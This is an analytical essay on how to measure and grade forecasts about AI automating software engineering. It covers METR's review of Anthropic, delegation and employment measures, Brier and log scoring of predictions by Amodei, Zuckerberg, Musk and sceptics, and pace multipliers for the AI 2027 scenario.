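METR treated the staff's self-reported speedups of up to 12x as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people had answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

METR found that AI still worked mainly as an assistant and had not yet made any highly significant contribution to the most important stages of model training without human help. METR did see signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It also found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

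#### How far outsiders can rely on it

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

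METR has interests too. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A group that needs this access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, but a group funded by donors worried about AI also has a reason to find something worrying. These incentives work against each other, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

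Company figures can also be too low, so routinely discounting them can make the error worse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered both the public and private versions of the company's August report, found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

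The assessment is strong evidence that AI helps software engineers a great deal, but much weaker evidence that it will replace them. Models could improve twice as fast as before while the company keeps every engineer. Engineers may even be more valuable to the company then, since each gets more done.

### Work that agents finish without help

Independence is closer than speed to what forecasts of full automation predict. The basic measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes to an acceptable standard without human intervention. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the 132 engineers Anthropic surveyed in August 2025 could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones. The figure is old for this field, but it illustrates how an engineer can use AI all day and still have to supervise most of its work.

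OpenAI more recently estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on about 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours. That rate doesn't measure how often the agents worked without help. If engineers had to step in during half of those successes, the agents would have completed only about 17% of the tasks on their own. Anyone who uses such figures to settle a prediction should require the company to report both the success rate and the share of tasks completed without help, and to define "stepping in". Answering an agent's question about what the customer wants should count as stepping in, because full automation includes finding that out.

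Task selection can inflate the result even if the company counts honestly. Engineers learn which jobs agents handle well and delegate those, so the success rate on delegated tasks can approach 100% while agents still can't do half the job. A fair test draws tasks at random from everything the team had to do in a month, including meetings and nighttime outages. It should also weight tasks by time. An agent that completes eight half-hour tasks alone and fails at two eight-hour tasks has done 80% of the tasks but only 20% of the work by hours.

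TheZvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects that, by Anthropic's internal figures, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of that research will be automated by the end of the year. Claude could "lead" research while people closely supervise it, so people could still have an essential role even if the mid-2027 forecast is accurate.

Any finite speed-up leaves some work for a person. At 4x, a task that used to take an hour still takes 15 minutes of human time, and at 12x it takes five. Full automation requires zero minutes, which no finite speed-up can reach. The last five minutes may be a formality, such as clicking a button to approve a change, or they may include the decision that everything else depends on. The only way to find out is to test whether the work still gets done without the person.

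A company could do this on a small scale by letting agents run a product for 12 weeks with no engineer on call, while customers keep asking for changes. One success would prove little, because the chance of a failure that needs an engineer could still be as high as 22% a week. At that rate, a product would have about a 5% chance of getting through 12 weeks without such a failure (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% a week, the company would need about 300 weeks without such a failure, for example 25 products for 12 weeks each. It should choose products with real users and plenty of planned changes, since old software that nobody changes can run for months without an engineer even if no AI is involved.

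### Employment

Employment figures come from public statistics instead of AI companies, and they are the natural test of a prediction that the occupation will disappear. They are a poor test of the claim that AI can do the work. The number of engineers that companies need is roughly

amount of software wanted / output per engineer.

If AI doubles output per engineer and customers want 2.5 times as much software, employment rises by 25%. If they want only 1.5 times as much, employment falls by 25%. AI is equally capable in both cases. The growth in American developer jobs up to 2019 therefore doesn't show that tools had automated nothing, and a fall after 2026 would not by itself show that AI had replaced people.

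Job vacancies react faster than employment, because a company stops advertising before it dismisses anyone. They are also noisier, because one advertisement may stand for ten openings or none, and vacancies fall when fewer people leave their jobs, even if the number of positions stays the same. Software hiring boomed during the pandemic and slowed when interest rates rose in 2022, so a comparison that starts at the peak will exaggerate the effect of any tool that arrived afterwards.

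Comparing age groups removes some of these influences. Researchers look at workers aged 22 to 25 because beginners often get the small, well-specified tasks that agents do best. Seldo's account of a collapsing junior market and a growing senior one fits that pattern. In an invented example, employment falls by 10% for young software engineers and rises by 5% for older ones, a gap of 15 points. If employment in jobs with little exposure to AI rises by 3% for both age groups, there is no gap in those jobs, and the 15-point gap is specific to software engineering.

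The comparison cancels out anything that affects all software workers or all young people equally, such as interest rates or a weak economy. But it can't cancel out effects specific to young software workers. Companies that hired too many people usually stop recruiting graduates first, and some move beginners' work to countries with lower wages. Managers may also cut junior hiring because they have heard that AI will soon do the work. In that case, the forecast would have caused part of the evidence for it, even if agents could not yet replace anyone.

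Better evidence would come from similar companies that gained access to the same agents at different times, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. If employment fell at each company soon after it gained access, and not before, AI would be the likely cause. Statisticians would still have to count people by the work they do rather than by job title. If Cherny's engineers are renamed "builders", official counts of software engineers could fall to zero while the same people do much the same job.

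### Matching the measure to the claim

A forecaster should choose the measure that fits the claim, even when figures for a lower rung are easier to get. For the third rung, that means comparing the output of agents alone with that of agents and engineers together, as in the definition of full automation. A drop of a few percent could be due to chance or disruption from the changeover, so the forecaster should also state beforehand how large a loss is acceptable. The 5% in the table is one reasonable choice.

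| Claim | Measure that can settle it | Position in November 2026 | Tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most lines of code | audited share of merged lines still in use after 90 days | true at Google and Anthropic by their own counts | share that includes scripts and drafts |
| AI finishes whole tasks alone | share of randomly drawn tasks that blind reviewers accept and nobody helped with | true of some tasks; about 35% success at OpenAI on research tasks of four to eight hours, before subtracting any with help | engineers' self-reported speed-up |
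| A company needs no human software engineers | output and reliability over a year without engineers, within 5% of a similar operation with them | no known case at a large software company; small applications only | layoffs, or faster progress with engineers still there |
| The occupation disappears | number of people paid to do the work under any title | not true; the work continues, though the junior market has shrunk | official count under the old job title |

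## Judging dated predictions by company leaders and sceptics

Even with a suitable measure, a grader has to work out what the speaker predicted, for when, and how confidently. Company leaders usually make predictions in interviews and on stage, and leave at least one of these unclear. Two careful graders can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence. If they follow a fixed procedure, they can see exactly where they disagree, though the prediction remains ambiguous.

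### A procedure in six steps

1. Find the exact words in a transcript or recording, and copy the hedges and the neighbouring sentences as well.
2. Decide whose code or jobs the speaker meant: everyone's, one company's or one team's.
3. Write resolution criteria, which fix the measure, the threshold, the deadline and the source that will settle the question.
4. Infer the probability that the speaker implied, as a range if necessary.
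5. Give a verdict under each fair reading: true, false, not yet due, or impossible to settle.
6. Score the implied probability against the outcome.

A grader should finish the first four steps before looking up the outcome. Otherwise they will be tempted to choose the reading of the prediction that gives the verdict they prefer.

Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027 but described such AI only in general terms, so Redwood Research wrote criteria for judging whether the forecast came true. From Anthropic's description, Redwood inferred that powerful AI could do three things with little or no human help: AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. The forecast clearly fails if AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood expects the criterion about AI research to be the easiest to judge,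 at least for people who work at AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait longer if the best models are not released.

These criteria don't determine whether a prediction came true if AI can do one of the three things but not the others. A complete rule would cover partial success and the possibility that the chosen source never publishes a figure.

### What Amodei predicted in March 2025

At a public Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He was less confident about AI writing essentially all of the code, saying that "we may be in a world" where that happens in twelve months. The first prediction was due by September 2025 and the second by March 2026.

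He also said that programmers would still have to specify what an application is for, make the main design decisions, integrate the code with other people's and judge whether a design is secure. He expected AI to take over these tasks eventually, but gave no date. His dated prediction was therefore only about lines of code, the lowest of the four rungs, and the fact that Anthropic still employs engineers doesn't show that it failed.

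He didn't say whose code he meant. The question was about jobs in general, and "a world" suggests all software. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the prediction, Ryan Greenblatt took him to mean Anthropic's own code and called this the charitable reading. It probably is, since Anthropic's staff have early access to the tools and good reason to use them. But a company that builds routine web forms might reach 90% sooner than one whose code is unusual.

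Greenblatt measured the share of lines merged into the company's shared code, counting only the kind of work that employees do or might have done. He left out code that models produce during their own training and scripts that are run once and never merged, but counted extra code that engineers would not have bothered to write without AI.

| Reading | Evidence from around the deadline | Verdict |
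|---|---|---|
| All software | 20 to 25% of code in production | false |
| Anthropic, merged code | about 50% | false |
| Anthropic, all useful code including one-off scripts | probably closer to 90% than to 50% | uncertain |
| Some teams at Anthropic, merged code | around 90% on a minority of teams | true, but not a fair reading |

The figure for AI's share of all software is rough. In September 2025, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude estimated the share from various industry surveys and gave the prediction an F. Other evidence gives similar figures. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in *Science* which found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the United States, and less elsewhere. Microsoft gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025. These figures are so far below 90% that measurement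 errors are unlikely to change the verdict.

The evidence about Anthropic is harder to check because Greenblatt's 50% estimate is based partly on private conversations with employees. But Amodei's own figure that September was "70, 80, 90%", so only the top of his range reached the threshold.

Counting all useful code could make the prediction correct, but only if Anthropic's staff ran many scripts. If AI wrote half of the merged lines and every line of the scripts, its overall share would reach 90% only with four lines of script for every merged line. That ratio is possible at a research company, but hard to measure.

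Amodei's prediction described a whole world, so a few teams or one kind of code can't fulfil it. Counting some teams as enough would make the prediction too easy to fulfil, because some part of the industry will nearly always be far ahead of the rest. A company can average 50% while a few of its teams reach 90%. If those teams write a quarter of the code, the others need to average only about 37%. Kinds of code can differ too. For example, the founder of the start-up Julius AI told The Information that he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of the code behind the visible parts of websites and apps.

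Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, also marks the prediction false, but on the ground that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Line count is a poor measure of automation, but grading by another measure tests a different prediction, because lines are the natural meaning of "90 percent of the code" and Amodei later used the word "lines" himself.

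### Later claims that the prediction had come true

The table lists claims about AI's share of Anthropic's code from September 2025, when the prediction fell due, to September 2026.

| Months after the prediction | Who | AI's share of code at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| 7 | Amodei, to Salesforce's Marc Benioff | 90% is "absolutely true", then only "on many teams" |
| 7 | Greenblatt | about 50% of merged code |
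| 10 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70 to 90% |
| 10 | Boris Cherny | "pretty much 100%" |
| 11 | Amodei, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel | 90% "happened at Anthropic" |
| 14 | Anthropic | over 80% of merged code |
| 18 | Anthropic's prospectus | over 90% of code contributions |

Amodei withdrew most of his claim to Benioff almost immediately, when Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic. News articles still reported that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Greenblatt doesn't blame the journalists, because Amodei never clearly corrected his first answer. Greenblatt concludes that Amodei's offhand remarks deserve little trust, even on simple factual questions, unless something more official supports them. He suggests putting such figures in system cards instead, where Anthropic has more safeguards against false statements.

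In February 2026, Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the prediction had come true "at least at some places". This answer leaves out the deadline. Even if AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code by February, the prediction was right only if it was doing so by the previous September. Dropping the deadline is an easy way to reinterpret a prediction, because a listener who hears that the event happened may not ask when.

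Amodei also told Patel that people had misunderstood him, and that 90% of lines is "a very weak criterion". He listed stronger ones: 100% of lines, 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, 100% of today's tasks, and 90% less demand for engineers. This clarification is fair because it fits what he said in March 2025 about the work left for programmers, but it doesn't show that his prediction came true on time.

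Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a more careful figure, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's code in May. According to a footnote, this is conservative because the company's records miss some of Claude's work and because the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. Suppose that of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 82, other programs generated eight and people wrote ten. Without the eight generated lines, Claude's share would be 82/92, or about 89%.

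By the company's own figures, AI's share of merged code reached 90% about 14 to 18 months after Amodei's prediction, depending on how one counts. He had predicted three to six months. Greenblatt's estimate of nine to 15 months was much closer, though possibly still too early. Amodei was right that AI's share would rise very fast at his company, but his date was about a year too early.

The prediction about "essentially all" code did not come true by March 2026 either, except for individual engineers such as Cherny. But Amodei said only that it "may" happen, which is compatible with either outcome, so his statement can be scored but not judged true or false.

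### The Brier score and the log score

To score the prediction of 90%, a grader needs a probability. Greenblatt reasons that someone who says "three to six months" probably has a median of about four and a half, which implies a chance of around 65% within six months. If the event has the same chance of happening each month until it does, a median of 4.5 months gives a similar probability by month six of 1 − 0.5^(6/4.5), or 60%. In the same conversation, Amodei said he was 70 or 80% confident in a much broader forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. An implied 65% is therefore reasonable, but it is Greenblatt's estimate of Amodei's confidence.

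The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event didn't happen, a forecaster who had given it a 65% chance would score (0.65 − 0)² ≈ 0.42, and a sceptic who had given it 10% would score 0.01.

The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

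log score = −log2(probability of the actual outcome).

This score is measured in bits, and lower is again better. Amodei's implied probability that AI would not reach 90% in time was 35%, which scores 1.51 bits. The sceptic gave the same outcome a probability of 90%, which scores 0.15 bits, about 1.4 bits better.

| Forecaster | Implied probability | If it doesn't happen | If it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
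| Amodei | 65% | Brier 0.42, log 1.51 | Brier 0.12, log 0.62 |
| Sceptic | 10% | Brier 0.01, log 0.15 | Brier 0.81, log 3.32 |

The right-hand column shows how much the sceptic risked. If AI had reached 90% by September 2025, Amodei would have led by 2.7 bits, about twice the sceptic's actual lead.

A reader can also use a lead in bits to work out how much to change their trust in the two forecasters. The sceptic gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.90, which is 2.6 times Amodei's 0.35. A reader who had thought each equally likely to be the better guide should now put the chance at 72% for the sceptic and 28% for Amodei. This is a real change, but it is based on a single question.

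Greenblatt had also expected the prediction to fail, and guesses that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. A lead of exactly one bit would mean Greenblatt had given the prediction a 30% chance of success, since the remaining 70% is twice the 35% chance of failure attributed to Amodei. His guess therefore implies a forecast slightly below 30%. But he hadn't published a probability beforehand, so the score depends on two reconstructed numbers, both chosen by Greenblatt.

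Each score depends heavily on the probability the grader infers. If Amodei's "I think" meant 50%, his Brier score is 0.25 and the sceptic leads by 0.8 bits. If it meant 80%, his score is 0.64 and the sceptic leads by 2.2 bits. A grader should report the range rather than a single number.

The same method works for the prediction that AI "may" write essentially all code within a year. If the prediction failed, its Brier score is 0.09 if "may" meant 30% and 0.25 if it meant 50%. The penalty is smaller than for the earlier prediction because "may" expressed less confidence.

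Forecasters use both scores because people get the best expected score by announcing the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 65% chance but announces 90% to sound confident. Their expected Brier score is 0.65 × 0.1² + 0.35 × 0.9² = 0.29. Announcing 65% would give a better expected score of 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.23. On a single event, someone who exaggerates can still get a better score by luck.

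The Brier score and the log score differ most for forecasters who claim to be certain. A wrong forecast of 100% has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but its log score is infinite. Graders who use the log score often treat "certainly" as 99%, which limits the loss to 6.6 bits.

### Zuckerberg on mid-level engineers

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could be "a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). He made a weaker claim on an earnings call later that month, saying he expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent with about the coding and problem-solving abilities of a good mid-level engineer (Meta, 2025). He also said on the call that he did not expect an AI engineer to be "extremely widely deployed" that year (Investment Wiki,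 *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2024 Q4*).

Zuckerberg's remark to Rogan can be graded, although he didn't define a mid-level engineer. Anthropic says its employees progress from tasks that others have specified to goals for which they design the approach themselves, so one fair test is whether AI could usually handle such open-ended work by the end of 2025. In Anthropic's own coding sessions, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That implies a success rate of about 26% in November 2025, which would be too low for a good mid-level engineer. These figures are approximate because Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded.

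On this reading, the prediction was false. If "probably" meant 70%, its Brier score is 0.49. The verdict is less clear if the AI only had to write code as well as a mid-level engineer. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff still thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues', but those colleagues may be better than typical mid-level engineers.

Meta's own progress is harder to judge. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's rebuilt AI group had not yet shipped its first models as of January 2026. That doesn't rule out an internal agent, and Zuckerberg's statement also covered other companies. The claim on the earnings call can't be graded, because nobody can show that building such an agent was impossible in 2025.

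In another prediction, quoted in Taylor's collection, Zuckerberg guessed in April 2025 that AI would write most of the code for certain efforts inside Meta within 12 to 18 months, by which he meant more than autocomplete. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* complains that he had moved the goalposts. The two predictions should be graded separately, because being a mid-level engineer and writing most of the code are different achievements, and the April prediction doesn't cancel the January one. The window for the April prediction closed in October 2026, but settling it requires Meta's own count for those projects.

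### When "might" becomes "will"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a bolder prediction, about engineers' work as a whole. According to the forum's machine-made transcript, he said "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from end to end. That window ends in January 2027, so the prediction should not be scored until then.

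Fortune reported the remark in three ways:

- Nolan wrote that the industry "may be" six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of the work, which is accurate.
- Fortune (2026) wrote in another article that models "would replace the work of all software developers within a year".
- In a third article, Fortune (2026) wrote that software engineers were "six to 12 months from being obsolete".

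The second version changes "might" to "would" and drops "most". The third changes a claim about work into a claim about people. Such changes can greatly affect the score. If "might" means 40% and the prediction fails, the Brier score is 0.16. If a grader uses the version with "would" and reads it as 90%, the score is 0.81, about five times as bad.

Resolution criteria for the Davos prediction could require that AI complete more than half of Anthropic's engineering work, weighted by hours, with no human help. Amodei had just been talking about engineers at his company when he made the prediction, but he didn't limit it to them, so a second verdict should cover software companies in general. In February he told Patel that AI would be able to do end-to-end coding in "one or two years", which allows until February 2028. That is a separate prediction, so missing the January 2027 date would still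 count against him even if the later prediction came true.

A headline can also exaggerate its article's claim. *It's going to be painful for a lot of people* (Munis, 2026) reports Cherny's claim that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of 2026. The headline refers to software engineers themselves going "extinct", which would not follow from a change of job title.

### Predictions by Musk and other optimists

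Elon Musk's predictions include coding without singling it out. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor's collection marks this prediction mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year. If not, he said, it would arrive "next year for sure", which makes the deadline 31 December 2026.

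The definition requires AI to be better at software engineering than every human engineer. It also requires AI to be better at everything else, so coding results alone could prove the prediction false but not true. If the prediction fails, it will score badly because it was made "for sure". Even if a grader reads that as 99%, the Brier score will be 0.98 and the log score 6.6 bits.

Some optimistic predictions do better. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. The model's 80% horizon was only 3.1 hours. The prediction therefore came true easily if succeeding half the time is enough, but failed if "able to" means usually succeeding. The sentence quoted in Taylor's collection doesn't give the success rate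 needed to choose between these readings.

Other remarks are too vague to grade under any reading. According to Windows Central, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said it was "possible that most developers are not coding" in 24 months, "or some amount of time". He added that he couldn't predict exactly when, so no outcome by any given date can contradict him.

### Predictions by sceptics

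Sceptics' predictions should be judged the same way, with the same attention to hedges. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor's collection lists this as correct, because AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task but could not manage four. Marcus added that he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI reliably solved none of them. Like "may", this wording makes no definite prediction, so it should not count for or against him.

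A sceptic deserves more credit for a correct prediction when more people disagreed with it. If his prediction implied a 90% probability and a typical forecaster would have said 85%, his lead is log2(0.90/0.85), or 0.08 bits. He would need about 17 such successes to match the 1.4 bits that a sceptic could have gained over Amodei. Sceptics can often be right by predicting that something extraordinary won't happen next year, so they should get substantial credit only when well-informed people expected it to happen.

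In 2023, Taylor said she wouldn't be surprised if AI solved a particular word puzzle by 2025, but thought it would probably fail at a similar task that people find easy. She marked her own prediction wrong and said she had underestimated progress.

Taylor G. Lunt, another sceptic, predicted in 2025 that AI would not "substantially" speed up software projects by the end of 2027. Testing this requires a threshold for "substantially", such as finishing comparable projects in two-thirds of the time, measured from the decision to build to the first release. Faster coding alone wouldn't refute the prediction, because it concerns whole projects. Lunt also rejected *AI 2027*'s forecast that, by July 2027, teams could make a game of 2025 quality in a month. This is easier to test, because one well-documented example would prove Lunt wrong.

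The technology writer Daniel Jeffries said that AI would not be doing "any job a human can do" within a year or two. He could have meant that AI won't do every job, which nearly everyone agrees with, or that it won't do even one, which a single fully automated occupation would refute. A grader who can't ask him which he meant should give a verdict on each reading when the period ends.

Greenblatt's forecast about Anthropic's "powerful AI" is much clearer, since he gave both a probability of 6% and resolution criteria. He will score 0.9 bits better than the 50% forecast he read into Anthropic's wording if powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, and 3.1 bits worse if it has. Calculating these scores in advance shows how much a confident sceptic stands to lose, and makes it harder for either side to argue later that the question was unimportant.

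The table lists the predictions that aren't due yet.

| Who | Prediction | Due | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherny | the title "software engineer" could be gone | 31 December 2026 | job titles at software companies |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human at anything | 31 December 2026 | one kind of work where people are still better would refute it |
| Amodei | AI might do most, maybe all, of engineers' work | January 2027 | audited share of work done without human help |
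| Anthropic; Greenblatt gives it 6% | "powerful AI" | 1 July 2027 | Redwood's three criteria |
| Lunt | no game of 2025 quality made in a month | July 2027 | one documented counterexample |
| Lunt | no substantial speed-up of software projects | 31 December 2027 | time from decision to first release |

### Whose predictions get collected

Of the 12 graded predictions about 2025 in Taylor's collection, only one, Marcus's, is marked simply correct. Taylor calls the new predictions she gathers each year a convenience sample, and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive progress, so the grades don't show that optimists are nearly always mistaken.

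Selective reporting can make a group look biased when it isn't. Suppose 20 executives each give an honest estimate of when the same event will happen, and their errors are as likely to be early as late. If journalists report only the three earliest dates, those dates will probably be too early. A fair record would include every dated claim from a fixed set of sources, such as all of a company's earnings calls over two years.

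Forecasters can also avoid the problem by registering their answers to someone else's questions. Planned Obsolescence did this on 13 December 2024, answering 11 questions about AI in 2025 in a survey whose organisers later recorded the results. Its forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. Anyone who had collected only the benchmark forecasts would have thought Planned Obsolescence too optimistic about AI in general.

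One forecast in the list above has an explicit number. The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems, in 2025. None did, and the collection marks the prediction false. But even when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 60% chance, about four in ten don't happen. The Brier score of 0.36 describes McLau's result better than "false" does, and many such scores together would show whether his 60% forecasts are reliable.

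### Punishing people for being specific

Counting failed predictions also favours people who never commit themselves. Amodei gave a threshold and a deadline and was wrong, while Garman can't be proved wrong because he gave neither. If graders only publish a list of failures, executives will learn to leave out thresholds and deadlines, and the public will lose the only forecasts it can check. Greenblatt worried that his own post would discourage such forecasts. He promised to praise company leaders who make meaningful short-term predictions, and asked Anthropic for more of them, covering the next three to 12 months and using more useful measures than lines of code.

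Brier scores alone don't solve this problem. A forecaster who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which is better than Amodei's 0.42 on this one question. A forecaster who says 65% and is right 65% of the time averages 0.23, only slightly better than 0.25. Informed forecasters score clearly better only over many questions, or on questions where they have good reason to be much more confident.

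Graders can reduce the penalty for being specific by comparing forecasters only on questions that all of them answered, so that nobody gains by staying silent. They can also report, with each person's average score, how many gradable predictions that person has made. An executive with 20 clear predictions and a mediocre score has told the public more than one who has no failures because none of their predictions could be graded.

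## Testing a forecast before its date arrives

If a forecast puts an automated coder (AC) in 2030 and also describes what should happen on the way there, a grader can start testing it years before 2030. The grader can compare the intermediate predictions with what has happened, estimate how fast progress has been relative to the forecast, and shift the end date to match. *AI 2027* suits this kind of test because it contains many dated numbers.

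### How to calculate a pace multiplier

A pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the predicted speed. If reality has reached a level that the forecast gave a date for, the calculation needs only two lengths of time:

pace multiplier = months the forecast allowed / months it really took.

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, predicted that leading AI companies would be worth $500 billion by June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication. The multiplier for this item is the predicted time divided by the actual time, 2/6, or about 0.33.

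If a measure has not reached its predicted level, a grader can use the share of the predicted rise that occurred. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real Python problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo give the best actual score as 74.5%. That is a rise of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, a multiplier of 0.19. The two methods can give different answers for the same item, so a grader should choose one for each kind of item before looking at the results.

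After combining the items into one multiplier, the grader rescales the end date:

new date = publication date + (months from publication to the event / pace multiplier).

The scenario moves from full coding automation (AC) to superintelligence during 2027. The table places AC at the start of that year, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end, 33 months after publication.

| Pace multiplier | AC | Superintelligence |
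|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | January 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.60 | March 2028 | November 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's own rounded figures for AC are mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and early 2028 at 60%.

This arithmetic assumes that the multiplier stays constant. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this assumption because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Using their full model, they moved the 65% dates from late 2027 to mid-2028 and from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

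### The gradings of February and August 2026

In February the two authors estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Item | Predicted for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
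| $500 billion valuation | June | October |
| 80% time horizon | two versions of the curve | 0.66x or 1.04x the predicted pace |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | a steady rise | behind |
| Computing power | rapid growth | mostly on pace, but perhaps no training run larger than GPT-4.5's |

The pace of AI's speed-up of research is hard to interpret because the authors' estimate for the end of 2025 only matches their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Suppose they first estimated a speed-up of 1.3x in April 2025 and predicted 1.6x by December, but now think the true figures were 1.1x and 1.3x. AI's contribution (the speed-up minus 1) tripled, although they had predicted it would only double. But the dates method gives a pace of zero, because the speed-up in December had only just reached the scenario's starting level.

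By July a preliminary analysis had raised the overall figure from 65% to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the items and how they were averaged. The scenario's largest error was in how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Its account of coding automation in early 2026 held up well, but its account of the middle of the year did not, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and the group did not think the leading American companies had reached the predicted level of security.

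### How much the choice of items and averages matters

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade their own forecast, so they could be generous. For example, the scenario said that coding agents in 2025 would take instructions through Slack or Teams, two workplace chat programs. They accept the spirit of this prediction because people did use agents more autonomously. But they doubt that much of the use went through those programs, and a stricter grader might have given the prediction half marks for that reason.

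An early outside check was more favorable than the authors' own assessment. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and concluded that reality was about a month behind. If four months of the scenario took five, the multiplier is 0.8 and AC is delayed by five months, from January to June 2027. However, the check covered the predictions that were easiest to verify, and the multiplier is very imprecise so soon after publication. Misjudging an event's date by one month changes it from 4/5 to 4/4, while a year later the same mistake would change it only from 12/16 to 12/15.

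The averaging method makes a large difference. The authors got 58–66% by grouping the predictions into categories before averaging. Averaging the individual predictions, which they consider a worse indicator, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The rescaled date for AC ranges from May 2027 (at 84%) to April 2028 (at 58%).

One argument for averaging by category is that eight predictions about computing power should not count eight times as much as a single prediction about coding uplift, meaning how much AI helps engineers. Suppose a scenario's eight computing predictions are all exactly on pace, its one benchmark prediction is at 0.5, and its one uplift prediction is at 0.3. The ten predictions average 0.88, but the three categories average 0.6. Equal weights for categories are also hard to defend, because someone who wants a date for AC should care far more about uplift than about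 public opinion.

Averaging multipliers also gives an earlier date than averaging the dates they imply. With a multiplier of 0.5, AC arrives 42 months after publication, and with a multiplier of 1.0 it arrives after 21 months, for an average of 31.5 months. With the average multiplier, 0.75, it arrives after 28 months.

For the August grading, the group removed old items, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. One reason to do this is that recent items are better evidence of the current trajectory. But SWE-bench Verified was among the slowest items, and removing a slow item raises the average even if nothing else has changed. For example, four items at 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 average 0.65, but the last three average 0.8. Some of the rise from 65% to 70–90% may therefore have come from removing items, and some from faster progress. The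 group could separate the two effects by publishing a new grade for the old list alongside the grade for the new one. Anyone can attempt this for the February items, because the group published a spreadsheet of them.

The largest single ambiguity came from the time-horizon curve that Lifland and Kokotajlo originally shared, which they say contained an error and did not match their model. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the April 2025 model in which events happen as fast as in *AI 2027*. Rescaling the AC date by this item alone gives November 2027 with the published curve and December 2026 with the corrected one.

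A grader judging how far to trust the group's publications should use 0.66, because readers in 2025 saw the wrong curve. The corrected curve is better for predicting the date of AC, since that prediction depends on whether the model's reasoning was right. But the authors chose the correction after publication, when some of the results were known, which is a good reason to report both.

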